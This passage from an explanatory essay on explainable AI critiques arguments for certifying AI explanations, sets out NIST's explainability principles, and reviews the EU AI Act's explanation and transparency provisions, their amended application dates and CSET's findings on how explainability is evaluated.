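Their experimental evidence is stronger, since several studies have found that explanations make people follow wrong advice. But one of their main examples does not isolate the effect of explanations. They report that in a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The biased predictions alone could account for that drop.

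Afroogh and colleagues also consider a compromise in which experts check the explanations, but reject it because an expert's approval would only give an unfaithful explanation more authority without making it true. This is a fair objection to asking experts whether an explanation sounds right, but it doesn't apply to experiments that measure whether people make better decisions with the explanation.

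Certified systems would still need to be tested with people. If a certified system is right 90% of the time, a doctor still has to notice when it is wrong, so certifiers should test doctors working with the system as well as the system alone. Afroogh and colleagues themselves cite a tool called Kuro that was 90% accurate but had only 10% user engagement, which an accuracy test would not have predicted.

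A certificate also gives people no information about their own case. The woman who was refused a loan might learn that experts had approved the lender's model, but not that the model had used the wrong figure for her debt.

### What standards and laws require

Phillips and colleagues wrote their principles for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute. They propose that an explainable system should give reasons for its outputs, its intended audience should understand those reasons (the "meaningful" principle), the reasons should reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only within its limits. The principles are not law, and they apply only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable.

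Phillips and colleagues describe ways to test whether an audience understands an explanation, and most of them involve people. Participants predict a model's output, complete a timed task or rate the explanation. But Phillips and colleagues also mention researchers who measure a model's size or complexity instead. They say that work on measuring meaningfulness is ongoing, and they don't require a user study.

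Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), a binding law, gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system has significantly affected them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, so an applicant refused a loan in the EU could make such a request. Article 86 allows exceptions under other laws and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

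Two other articles concern transparency. Article 13 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 50 requires disclosures, such as telling people they are talking to an AI system or marking AI-generated content, but does not require anyone to explain a decision.

The EU changed several of the Act's dates in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason complying had become harder than expected. The current dates come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

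| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 50, disclosure | 2 August 2026, with a delay to 2 December 2026 for marking content from some systems already on the market |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 in the original Act, with some doubt since the amendment |
| Article 13, high-risk uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

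Article 86's start date is in doubt because the article depends on the category of high-risk systems, and most rules for those systems now start later. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, obligations that the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates. The right therefore appears to apply already, but the Parliament's timeline does not list it separately. Anyone who wants to rely on it before December 2027 can check the dates in the amended text of Article 113.

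None of these provisions requires a user study. Under the amended Article 60, developers "may" test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them. A lender could answer the woman's request under Article 86 with the loan table, and the article does not require the lender to check whether applicants understand it. A regulator might ask how the lender knows that its explanations are "clear and meaningful". A study with past applicants would be a good answer, but the lender could try to satisfy the regulator in other ways.

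Technical standards could be more demanding and require tests with users. A high-risk system is presumed to comply with the Act if it follows the relevant harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The European Parliament reports that those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management, so there is still time to include such tests in the others.

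Standards based on current research practice might not include user studies. *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, published in February 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed research on explainable recommendation systems. It found five kinds of evaluation: case studies, comparisons, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. According to CSET's summary, researchers strongly favoured checking whether a system met their own specifications over checking whether it worked as intended in the real world. They also defined explainability in different ways and did not clearly distinguish it from interpretability.

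CSET cautions that the results may not apply to AI other than recommendation systems. These systems often suggest films or products, and researchers may test medical tools more carefully. Still, CSET warns that policies for trustworthy AI may fail if researchers understand and measure trustworthiness differently. It advises governments to invest in evaluation standards and in people who can judge the quality of an evaluation. If the European standards adopted the checks that CSET found most often, a company could comply without learning whether its users understood the explanations.
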